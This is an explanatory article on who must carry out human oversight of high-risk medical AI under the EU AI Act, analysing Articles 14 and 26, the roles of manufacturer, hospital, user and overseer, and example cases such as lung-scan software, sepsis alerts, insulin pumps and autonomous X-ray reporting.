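# Who Should Oversee a High-Risk Medical AI System under the EU AI Act?

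## What does the EU AI Act require of the people who oversee medical AI?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules concern AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include most AI medical devices. The Act requires human oversight of these systems, which means that people must be able to follow what the system is doing, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

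In an ordinary case, a hospital radiologist opens a chest CT scan on which software has circled a small shadow in the left lung. The radiologist decides that the shadow is a blood vessel, dismisses the mark and writes the report. A medical physicist compares a month of the software's marks with the final diagnoses and finds that false alarms have doubled since the hospital replaced a scanner. The head of radiology, who could switch the software off, hasn't heard about any of this.

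The radiologist provides case-level oversight by judging the system's output for one patient and accepting, rejecting or overriding it. The physicist's work is part of system-level oversight, which means watching performance across many patients and stopping or limiting the system when performance falls. The physicist has found drift, a change in accuracy over time because patients, equipment or software have changed, but cannot stop the system alone. In *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare*, Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025) ask who bears final responsibility for a clinical decision when human control exists formally but is limited or superficial in reality. They warn that unless the line of responsibility is clear, responsibility becomes so diffuse that patients' safety suffers.

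The relevant rules are mainly in Article 14 of the Act, which binds the manufacturer, and Article 26, which binds the hospital. Understanding them requires some background on each party's role and on which devices the articles cover.

### Two sets of law for one device

The EU regulated software that reads scans well before the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR, Regulation (EU) 2017/745) covers medical devices generally, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR, Regulation (EU) 2017/746) covers tests on samples from the body, such as blood or tissue. The main guide to how the AI Act fits with these regulations is a set of questions and answers from June 2025 by the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of member state representatives. MDCG (2025) explains that the device regulations deal with the risks of medical software but do not explicitly address the risks peculiar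 to AI, and that the AI Act fills this gap, so a manufacturer has to satisfy both at the same time. The answers are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law.

The law firm Taylor Wessing recounts that MedTech Europe, the German association BVMed and others lobbied for medical AI to be regulated through the device regulations alone, and that the European Parliament proposed moving those regulations to the part of the AI Act's annex where most of the Act does not apply directly. Negotiators rejected this in May 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act that July, moved machinery there but left medical devices where they were. A pending revision of the MDR and IVDR could reopen the question.

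The two sets of law use different names for the people involved. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. For a medical device, this is the manufacturer. The deployer is the person or organisation using the system under its own authority. This is usually the hospital or practice. A notified body is an organisation officially authorised to check that products meet EU law before they go on sale.

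The European Union's device regulation also defines a "user" as any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device. The AI Act does not define this term, and MDCG warns against treating "deployer" as a synonym for "user". In the case above, the software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist is the user. A radiologist who owned the practice would be both deployer and user.

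The overseer is the natural person the deployer has assigned to carry out human oversight of the system. The radiologist may well be that person, but using the system does not by itself make someone the overseer.

### Which medical AI is high-risk?

To be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system must meet two conditions. It must be a product covered by certain EU laws, including the MDR and IVDR, or a safety component of such a product. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. For medical devices, this depends in practice on whether the device needs a notified body, and MDCG explains which classes do.

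| Type of device | Notified body needed, and so high-risk? |
|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI (products without a medical purpose) | Yes, except non-invasive products in class I |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes |
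| Devices that a health institution makes for itself under Article 5(5) MDR or IVDR | No |

Most AI devices fall into MDR class IIa or IVDR class B or higher, so most are high-risk under the AI Act. The label is a little misleading, because class IIa is near the bottom of the device scale, yet an AI system in that class is called high-risk just like one in class III. The device class determines the AI Act status, so being high-risk under the Act does not move a device into a higher MDR class.

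The 2026 amendments narrowed what counts as a safety component. An AI feature no longer counts if it has no bearing on safety and serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health. This helps the maker of a scanner with a scheduling function. It does little for the maker of the lung software, which is itself a medical device and can therefore be high-risk without being a safety component.

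In-house devices are the exception that matters most for hospitals. If the hospital's own data scientists had trained the lung software on its scans, Article 5(5) MDR would allow the hospital to use it under certain conditions. The hospital may not pass the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. It must work under a quality management system, publish a declaration about the device, and justify in its documentation why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, confirms that no notified body assesses a device that meets these conditions. The device therefore does not meet the Article 6(1) test, and the oversight duties below do not apply to it under that article.

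Hogan Lovells' *MDCG published new guidance on the interplay between the MDR & IVDR*, a law firm's summary, describes in-house devices as outside the high-risk group "unless assessed by a notified body". A hospital can choose to have a notified body certify its quality management system, but this should not make its in-house devices high-risk, because Article 6(1) depends on whether the law requires the assessment.

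It is still odd that the AI Act's oversight rules protect patients whose scans go through a commercial product but not those whose scans go through software the hospital built itself, since both groups face much the same risk. Article 5(5) narrows the gap by also requiring the hospital to review its clinical experience with the device and correct what goes wrong, which covers a good part of system-level oversight. The MDCG acknowledges the risks of in-house AI and promises further guidance on it.

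### Article 14: what the manufacturer must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs. All five concern how a high-risk AI system is designed and supplied, so they mainly place duties on the manufacturer.

Paragraph 1 sets out the general duty. The manufacturer must design the system, including its human-machine interface, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. A radiologist whose screen showed a circle but hid the image underneath could not oversee the system effectively, because they would have no way to check anything.

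Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements. Manufacturers therefore cannot use oversight to excuse poor training data or weak accuracy. The MDCG takes the same view for medical devices. It treats oversight as a form of risk management, in which the manufacturer first makes the design as safe as possible, then adds protective measures such as alarms, and only then relies on safety information for users.

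The same paragraph also extends oversight to misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. For example, if the lung software is meant for adults but a busy department is likely to run a teenager's scan through it eventually, the manufacturer has to consider how a human would notice.

Under paragraph 3, the measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. More autonomous systems often need stronger controls, but more human intervention is not always safer. The MDCG gives the example of robotic surgery, where a healthcare professional watches the operation and can override the machine to varying degrees. However, the software of a highly autonomous surgical device should not let a human intervene at a critical moment if that would put the patient at risk.

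Paragraph 3 divides the measures into those that the manufacturer builds into the system, where technically feasible, and those that it identifies for the deployer to carry out. A manufacturer may use either or both. For the lung software, a built-in measure might block all output when the image quality is too low, and a measure for the hospital might require a radiologist to read the scan before seeing the marks. In either case, the manufacturer has to work out the measure before the product goes on sale. A hospital planning its oversight should therefore start with the manufacturer's documents, and it has good reason to complain if it finds nothing useful in them.

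Paragraph 4 is the heart of the article. The manufacturer must supply the system in such a way that the overseers are able to do five things, as far as appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it;
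- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in a given situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar.

The radiologist in the example exercised the abilities in (c) and (d) within a minute or so, by reading the circle correctly and dismissing it. Point (b), on automation bias, applies to the same moment. The Act singles out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, as the lung software does. But it requires only that the overseer be enabled to remain *aware* of automation bias, and whether awareness does much to reduce the bias has to be tested by experiment.

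Points (a) and (e) apply to more than one patient. If wrong circles double after a change of scanner, that is unexpected performance in the sense of (a), but nobody can see it from one scan, where a wrong circle could be chance. The stop button in (e) makes sense on a machine that moves or delivers something. With software that only marks images, the radiologist can ignore a mark, but switching the tool off for the whole department is normally a management decision. The five abilities therefore cover oversight of both individual cases and the whole system, and nothing in the list indicates that the same person must have all of them. The text refers to "natural persons" in the plural and mentions no profession.

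Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers only in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. This rule does not cover medical devices, so Article 14 does not require a second human reader for them, though having one may be good medical practice.

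### Article 26: what the hospital must do

Article 14 can only make oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 26* makes the deployer responsible for finding someone to carry it out.

Paragraph 1 requires the hospital to take technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the system according to the instructions for use. These instructions contain the manufacturer's information on the system's purpose, limits, users and oversight measures. Leaving the manual on a shared drive is unlikely to be enough as an organisational measure.

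Much of the debate about medical oversight depends on paragraph 2, which is a single sentence. The hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and make sure they get the support they need. The paragraph doesn't list qualifications, set a minimum number of training hours or specify a job title. (The Act has a separate and looser duty to support the AI literacy of staff.) But the word "assign" means that an overseer must be someone the hospital has chosen for the task, and the hospital in the example would struggle to name anyone. The radiologist has competence for the single case, the physicist has the figures, and the head of department has the authority.

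Paragraph 3 leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the oversight measures indicated by the manufacturer. This is the best textual support for dividing the work between several people. The hospital must still comply with paragraphs 1 and 2 and with its other duties under EU or national law. If the instructions for use require a radiologist to review every mark, the hospital can choose which radiologist and on which shift, but it cannot give the review to a technician. Manufacturers can therefore do much to determine who oversees the system through what they write in the instructions.

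Paragraph 5 (paragraph 4 concerns the quality of input data that the hospital controls) is about watching the system over time. The hospital must monitor its operation on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information to the manufacturer. Two situations trigger stronger duties:

- If the hospital has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and it must suspend use.
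- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and after that the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has a wider definition, which includes events that might have led to such harm. If the software fails to mark a tumour and someone at the hospital happens to spot it the next day, that near miss can be a serious incident under the MDR. It probably isn't one under the AI Act, though it could still give the hospital reason to inform the manufacturer.

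Paragraph 5 places the duty to monitor and suspend on the deployer as an organisation and does not tie it to the overseers of paragraph 2. But Article 14(4)(a) requires that overseers be able to monitor the system, so the two duties overlap. A hospital could give both to one person. It could also leave single cases to the radiologists and have the physics department monitor the trend, provided that someone with the power to suspend the software is told when the trend worsens. In the example, nobody had arranged for that person to be told, and the duty to suspend depends on it. The hospital already has some of the data it needs for monitoring, because paragraph 6 requires it to keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months.

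Side by side, the duties look like this.

| Matter | Manufacturer (provider) | Hospital (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | States the intended purpose and writes the instructions for use | Uses the system according to those instructions |
| Oversight measures | Builds some in and identifies others for the hospital | Carries out the measures left to it, organised as it sees fit |
| People | Makes the five abilities possible and gives information on any special training | Assigns overseers with competence, training, authority and support |
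| Performance over time | Runs a post-market monitoring system across all customers | Monitors the system on site and informs the manufacturer |
| Signs of danger | Identifies the need for corrective action and applies it | Reports the risk and suspends use |

The manufacturer depends on the hospital to tell it when a scanner has changed, and the hospital depends on the manufacturer to tell it whether other hospitals have the same trouble.

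### When the duties start

These oversight duties are law, but as of December 2026 none of them applies to AI in medical devices. The European Union's amending regulation, widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act, a separate list of uses such as recruitment, the duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027.

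The rules were delayed because the technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were behind schedule. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the European Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates. Some older material therefore gives outdated dates. MDCG uses August 2027, and Brodersen and colleagues use August 2026.

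Some systems will remain exempt from the Act's high-risk rules after August 2028. If a manufacturer has lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the EU market before that date, the rules apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. Later units of the unchanged model are also exempt. MDCG interpreted the exemption more narrowly, counting each unit separately. The exemption covers deployers too, so a hospital could still be using lung software in 2029 with no duty under Article 26 to assign an overseer. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. That deadline would presumably apply to many public hospitals. Software changes often, so some products may lose the exemption early, depending on which updates count as significant.

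The Commission could also still reduce the manufacturer's obligations. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt acts specifying where device law already gives equal or better protection, and there it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, which include Article 14. The MDR seems unlikely to match everything in Article 14, such as its coverage of automation bias, because the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The Commission cannot use this power to limit the hospital's duty to assign competent overseers, because that duty is in Article 26.

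## Must the overseer be the person who uses the system?

The AI Act does not state whether the overseer must be the person who uses the system. The hospital with the lung software could name as overseer the radiologist who reads the scans, the medical physicist who studies the monthly figures, or both. The question is difficult partly because medical device law and the AI Act focus on different people.

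### User, deployer and overseer

MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) explains that device law requires manufacturers to apply usability engineering, which means designing and testing a device so that its intended users can use it safely. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, taking account of what users know and whether training would help. Under IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering, the manufacturer writes a user profile that describes the intended users, including their training and working conditions.

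The profile for the lung software might describe a qualified radiologist who reads dozens of scans a shift in a darkened room and is often interrupted. The manufacturer designs the screen for that person and then tests it with people who fit the description.

The AI Act starts from the organisation, because a deployer's duties depend on having authority over the system's use rather than on operating it. By contrast, Hogan Lovells points out in *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices* that the user under the MDR has no regulatory duties. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines more than sixty terms for the AI Act but not "overseer", which is shorthand for a longer phrase in Articles 14 and 26.

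| Term | Where it comes from | For the lung software | What settles who it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | MDR | The radiologist, and anyone else who works the software | The fact of using the device |
| User profile | IEC 62366-1 | A written description of a typical radiologist | The manufacturer's choice |
| Deployer | AI Act, Article 3(4) | The hospital | Authority over the system's use |
| Overseer | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whoever the hospital names | The hospital's assignment |

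MDCG's statement that "deployer" cannot be understood as referring to "user" follows from these definitions. It distinguishes the organisation from the individual who uses the system, but does not settle whether that individual is also the overseer. On human oversight, MDCG adds only that good mechanisms and instructions should allow supervision "by healthcare professionals and institutions", which fits almost any arrangement.

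Older literature adds to the confusion because the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act used "user" for what the final text calls the deployer. In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, Enqvist (2023) already asked "by whom" oversight would be carried out under that proposal. Even careful writers mix the terms. Hogan Lovells writes as if users and overseers were always the same people, advising manufacturers to build interfaces that let "users" override the AI and then saying that the hospital must make sure the people it assigns to oversight are competent.

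### The case for the same person

The Act can be read either as requiring the overseer to be the person who uses the system or as allowing the hospital to appoint someone who never uses it.

The best argument for the same-person reading comes from points (c) and (d) of Article 14(4), on interpreting and overriding outputs. In the text the European Commission publishes, point (d) applies "in any particular situation". The radiologist can interpret a mark and override it while the scan is open and the report is still unwritten. A physicist who hears about the mark a week later can do neither in time. Point (d) also mentions reversing an output, which could include a later correction, and radiologists do amend reports. But a correction is little use to a patient who has already had the wrong treatment, or no treatment.

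Point (b), on automation bias, also suggests that the overseer should be the person who uses the system, because the software may distort the judgement of whoever makes the decision. Warning somebody in another department about that bias would not help much.

AESIA's *human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, comes close to treating the overseer and the user as the same person. It places final responsibility for a decision on the people who interact with the system and recommends that, in high-risk uses, a person should usually validate each action. The validation recommendation goes further than Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to override any output but not that they approve every one.

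The most persuasive argument may be a practical one. If the radiologist counts only as a user, the hospital's duties towards overseers under Article 26(2) do not cover the one person who can catch a wrong output before it affects the patient. The radiologist would be covered only by the Act's looser duty on AI literacy.

### The case for a free choice

Supporters of the free-choice reading can point to four features of the text, and they are not equally strong.

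The most obvious clue is the word "assign", which shows that using the system is not enough to make someone its overseer. If it were, the hospital would have nothing to assign. But the word doesn't show that someone can oversee the system without using it, because a hospital could assign oversight to all its radiologists by putting it in their job descriptions.

The plural "natural persons" proves very little. Legislators write in the plural out of habit, and the phrase would also cover twenty radiologists who each oversee their own cases.

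Article 26(3), as the European Commission publishes it, is better evidence because it preserves a hospital's freedom to organise its own resources. A hospital uses that freedom when it gives some oversight measures to radiologists and others to physicists. But if the manufacturer's measures require the user to carry them out, the hospital can't assign them to anyone else.

Article 14(5) sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. The legislators set no such number for medical devices, which looks deliberate given that they did so for biometric identification. This is good evidence that one overseer can be enough and that a hospital may have more. It is weaker evidence about who the overseers may be, since a rule on numbers does not address whether any of them must use the system.

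A more basic argument comes from outside the Act. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop" from a person "on the loop" by what would happen if that person did nothing. If there would be no decision, the person is in the loop. If the system would produce its output anyway, but the person could step in to change or stop it, the person is on the loop. Someone whose signature is required is therefore in the loop, even if signing has become routine.

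Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor operations and intervene to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Oversight in this sense is either present or absent. A doctor who has to click "approve" on every output, and does so without looking, is in the loop but provides no oversight.

The radiologist who signs a report is therefore a gate in the reporting process. The same radiologist may also be an overseer, but that is a separate role with its own demands, and Baum and Laux see tension between the two. They argue that running a process makes a person familiar with it but can also lead to conflicts of interest, automation bias and a loss of critical distance. They accept that sometimes the only plausible overseer is the person already doing the work. In that case they recommend designing the system to show where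 the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark, and adding a second layer of oversight elsewhere in the organisation. They do not present this as an interpretation of the AI Act, so it supports the free-choice reading more as good policy than as law.

Judges are in a similar position to clinicians, because they too may receive a recommendation on each case and decide whether to follow it. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) considers whether the judges who use such a system could also be made responsible for overseeing it. After examining their skills, motivations and biases, it concludes that the task is "too big" for them alone and proposes involving them in another way. The comparison has limits, since a radiologist learns the truth about some cases from biopsies and follow-up scans, and a judge seldom gets anything so definite. But neither can see how the system performs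 in other people's cases.

### How much the text settles

Several scholars and lawyers have found the Act unclear on this point. Solaiman and Malik (2024), in *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, write that it is not clear who in a hospital might get the training and responsibility that Article 26(2) requires. The legal publication In Principle, in *Human oversight of AI systems*, finds that the Act's aims clearly call for oversight but that the specific duties of those who use AI are less clear. The same uncertainty arises in recruitment, where the compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the question of whether the developer, the recruiter or someone in another role is responsible for oversight.

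Other writers fill the gap without remarking on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 26(2) as requiring "technical knowledge, training and authority", which would favour the physicist. The Act's word is "competence", which could just as well mean clinical competence. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, which uses an imaginary hospital system as its example, refers to "human oversight personnel" who will detect errors and discriminatory outcomes, as though they were a separate staff group.

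| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The hospital must assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | Text, Article 26(2) |
| The system must enable those people to override an output in any particular situation, as far as appropriate and proportionate | Text, Article 14(4)(d) |
| At least two people must confirm an output | Text, but only for remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) |
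| "Deployer" does not mean "user" | MDCG's non-binding view, which follows closely from the definitions |
| Using a system makes someone its overseer | Interpretation, and hard to square with the word "assign" |
| At least one overseer must be able to act on the single case in time | Interpretation, well supported where a clinician acts on each output |
| A hospital may also appoint overseers who never use the system | Interpretation, supported by Article 26(3) |

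The last two statements are compatible, and together they are probably the best reading of the Act. The user will often have to be an overseer but need not be the only one. How well this works depends a good deal on the device.

### Four cases

Suppose that device law requires a notified body to assess each of the following four systems, so that all of them are high-risk.

The radiologist with the detection aid is the easiest case for the same-person reading, because the radiologist can form an opinion without the software and dismiss a mark before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux give the example of breast screening, where the software flags likely abnormalities and the radiologist reviews the image in light of the patient's history. The same-person reading is harder to apply to Article 14(4)(a), which covers detecting unexpected performance. A department could make all twenty of its radiologists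 overseers and they could still miss a doubling in false marks, because each of them sees only a share of the scans and nobody counts the false marks.

The free-choice reading has the opposite problem, because it would let the hospital assign oversight to the physicist alone, who could never override a mark in time. Radiologists would still override marks as part of their ordinary work, but the hospital would have no duty under Article 26(2) to train them for this, the most important safeguard in the arrangement.

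A ward nurse may receive phone alerts from software that uses a patient's pulse, temperature and blood results to detect possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse is a user of the system and the first person at the bedside, but may lack the authority to oversee it. If the ward's protocol requires nurses to pass every alert to a doctor, the nurse cannot disregard one, let alone change the threshold that triggers them. The most dangerous error is a missed case of sepsis. There is then no alert to interpret, so the nurse can catch the mistake only by noticing independently that the patient looks ill.

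Baum and Laux discuss a similar warning system in intensive care. Their overseer can override the system's priorities, adjust its alarm thresholds, and go to senior staff or the manufacturer when the system misses a pattern. Few ward nurses have these powers. Baum and Laux also suggest that long use of the system can change a clinician's idea of what a deteriorating patient looks like, and that this change persists even when the clinician overrides an alert. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but if it is right, the most experienced users may be the least independent check on the system.

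So there is a case for appointing someone other than the user, but that person must be available when alerts come. A sepsis specialist who works office hours cannot override an alert at three in the morning. The doctor on call has the authority and arrives in time once the nurse has rung, but may never have opened the software, and would need enough training to judge how far to trust an alert.

When a patient uses a device at home, the duty to assign an overseer may depend on who supplied it. A patient with an insulin pump is a user under the MDR, which includes lay people in its definition. Under the AI Act, however, someone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. Article 2(10), reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, also excludes the obligations of people who use AI in a purely personal capacity. If a hospital provides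 the pump under its own authority, Solaiman and Malik presume that the hospital is the deployer, and it must then assign an overseer. Article 26(2) does not require the overseer to be an employee, but it would be strange if a hospital could meet its duty by assigning oversight to the patient, whom the duty is meant to protect and who cannot oversee the pump while asleep.

Solaiman and Malik ask how a clinician appointed as overseer would learn of a risk that the patient, who uses the system every day, cannot recognise. AESIA's answer, in a hypothetical example of a smart insulin pump, is to have a doctor validate or adjust each dose before the patient takes it, have technicians monitor the software, and give the patient explanations and training. This would work for a device that proposes a few doses a day, but no doctor could keep up with a pump that adjusts the flow every few minutes.

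If the patient buys the device in a shop, the free-choice reading cannot apply, because no deployer has a duty to choose an overseer. Article 14 still binds the manufacturer, which must design the system for human oversight even though nobody will appoint an overseer. The Act does not say so explicitly, but it is sensible for the manufacturer to treat the patient as the overseer when designing the device and to build in more protection, such as dose limits that the patient cannot exceed.

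The fourth system reads chest X-rays, issues a report by itself when it finds nothing wrong, and passes the rest to a radiologist. No user is in a position to oversee the reports it issues by itself. The radiographer who took the X-ray doesn't see the output, and the family doctor who receives the report has no image to check it against. If the overseer had to be the person using the system on each case, such a system could hardly be lawful. But Article 14(3) requires manufacturers to match oversight to the system's level of autonomy, which implies that some high-risk systems will be fairly autonomous.

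Commentators disagree about whether a human must be present. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system. AESIA holds that a human must be present at some point in the process, and it does not particularly recommend leaving review until afterwards in high-risk uses, because the harm may be hard to reverse. The first reading is closer to the Article's wording, but AESIA's advice may be better for a system that could miss a cancer.

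Under the free-choice reading, the overseer could be a radiologist who audits a sample of the cleared X-rays each week and can switch the system off. But the phrase "in any particular situation" is a problem for this arrangement too because, as Baum and Laux explain, a periodic review after the event can change how the system behaves in future but not the decision already made. A hospital could avoid this problem by holding the day's normal reports until the evening, so that a radiologist can withdraw any of them before they go out. It could also let the referring doctor insist on a human reader, which would satisfy the part of point (d) about deciding not to use the system.

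Another option is to set limits beforehand, for instance by excluding children and anyone with a history of cancer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14. The paper leaves open who would be responsible for it, but suggests that the responsibility could fall to the deployer under Article 26.

A hospital that satisfied Article 14 in one of these ways might still not comply with Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop. The Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can count as a solely automated decision, but that ruling does not settle whether marking an X-ray as normal can too.

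### What a separate overseer means for the manufacturer

Article 14 requires the manufacturer, as provider, to enable oversight by people whom the deployer will choose later. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias arises among the people the deployer assigns, but the duty to enable awareness of it falls on the provider. A manufacturer that assumes the overseer is the user can cover both roles with one design. If the overseer is somebody else, the manufacturer has roughly twice the work.

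If a physicist oversees a system that a radiologist uses, the two would need separate user profiles. The radiologist knows anatomy, has perhaps a few minutes per scan and wants as few distractions as possible. The physicist knows statistics, reviews the figures once a month and may not have access to patients' histories. Whether device law *requires* a profile for the physicist is a matter of interpretation. If the physicist works with a monitoring screen that belongs to the device, the definition of a user as "any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device" seems broad enough to apply. If the physicist exports the data to a spreadsheet, it is harder to say that the physicist is using the device. Even if the physicist is not a user under device law, Article 14(1) of the AI Act would still require interface tools that make effective oversight possible.

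The two people also need different screens. AESIA expects the interface to serve both technical and non-technical staff. In its insulin example, doctors see in medical language whether the doses are having the right effect, and the technicians who monitor the system see the same information from a technical perspective. For the lung software, the radiologist needs to see the mark and the image underneath it. The physicist needs the rate of false marks by month and by scanner, ideally with a warning when it rises, but that rate would mostly clutter the radiologist's screen.

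The radiologist and the physicist therefore need separate instructions. The radiologist has to know which kinds of shadow the software tends to get wrong. The physicist has to know what rate of false marks is normal, how many scans it takes before a change means anything, and whom to tell. A hospital could usefully ask any manufacturer some of the questions in the recruitment checklist: whether the measures left to the deployer are feasible, whether there are instructions for carrying them out, and whether there is a continuing channel for feedback as new risks appear.

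Testing is probably the largest burden. MDCG notes that the AI Act adds human oversight to the things a manufacturer must validate. A usability test with fifteen radiologists may show that they dismiss false marks correctly, but it would not show whether a physicist would spot a doubled error rate. That needs a separate test with physicists. AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberately wrong outputs in a test environment, such as an unsuitable insulin dose that the doctor has to recognise and correct. The equivalent for a physicist would be several months of simulated figures with a fault starting somewhere in the middle. It is an open question how many physicists would have to find the fault, and how soon. Baum and Laux observe that there is no ground truth for what is "safe enough" in human oversight.

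All this gives manufacturers a reason to name only the user as overseer in the instructions, because they then don't have to prepare a profile, a screen and a round of tests for anyone else. Article 26(1) requires the hospital to follow those instructions. If the hospital also wants its physicists to watch the error rate, it may have to build the tools for them itself.

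## Which skills does oversight take, and why does one person rarely have them all?

Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, note that people can interpret human oversight in two ways. It can mean verifying the system's outputs, for instance by confirming a lesion that a hospital's lung software has detected, or ensuring that the system functions properly, for instance by reviewing its logs. Verifying outputs is case-level oversight, and ensuring that the system functions properly is part of system-level oversight.

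Someone can be excellent at case-level oversight and poor at system-level oversight. Overseeing a case takes seconds or minutes and relies on the image and the patient's history, while overseeing the system takes weeks or years and relies on the records of thousands of patients.

Some problems take both clinical and statistical skills to detect. Shojaei and colleagues study software that classifies prostate MRI scans and displays a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the region it finds suspicious. They suggest watching for a gradual fault where the software still classifies cases correctly but its heatmaps move further and further from the tumour. A radiologist can recognise a misplaced heatmap, but someone has to count the cases radiologists record to see that they are becoming more common.

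### The five abilities, one at a time

Article 14(4) does not label its five abilities as medical or technical, so the division in this table is an interpretation.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Medical knowledge | Technical knowledge | Main level |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand capacities and limits, monitor operation | What counts as an error, and which errors harm patients | Training data, error rates, statistics, effects of new equipment and software versions | Both |
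| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | How to reach an opinion without the output | Where the system is weak, and how often staff follow it when it is wrong | Case |
| (c) Interpret the output | What the finding means for this patient | What a score measures, where the threshold lies, what a heatmap can't show | Case |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Enough to judge the case better than the system does | Little, beyond recording the override properly | Case |
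| (e) Intervene or stop the system | What happens to patients while it is off | How to halt it safely, or for one scanner only | System |

Ability (a) takes the widest range of knowledge. Its monitoring part requires statistical skill, but someone must first make a medical decision about what to count. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software on about 116,000 past screenings from the UK's National Health Service. The software's sensitivity, the share of cancers that it flagged, was 91% when they counted only cancers found at the screening itself, and 54% when they also counted cancers found over the next 39 months. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who compared a hospital's results with the wrong one would raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

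*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. A clinician therefore needs to be able to read the image unaided and to know roughly where the software tends to fail, so they know when to be most careful.

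Interpreting an output under (c) can take technical as well as medical knowledge, because it can depend on a technical detail that isn't on the screen. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. Cancers found at screening had a median score of 75 on Siemens machines and 28 on Philips machines. A radiologist who had learned on a Siemens machine that a score of 28 is little cause for concern would be badly wrong to assume the same at a Philips site.

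Heatmaps are not a reliable substitute for this knowledge. In *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four American imaging and medical physics societies, Kitamura, Kline and colleagues (2025) warn that heatmaps may be less reliable than explanations from a model designed to be explainable, and that users should know the difference. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, find that researchers rarely test whether clinicians understand heatmaps. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) does not mention the system's *input*, though understanding it can be just as important. In prostate imaging, a missing or corrupted scan sequence can make the output worthless, and the person operating the MRI machine may be the first to know about the problem.

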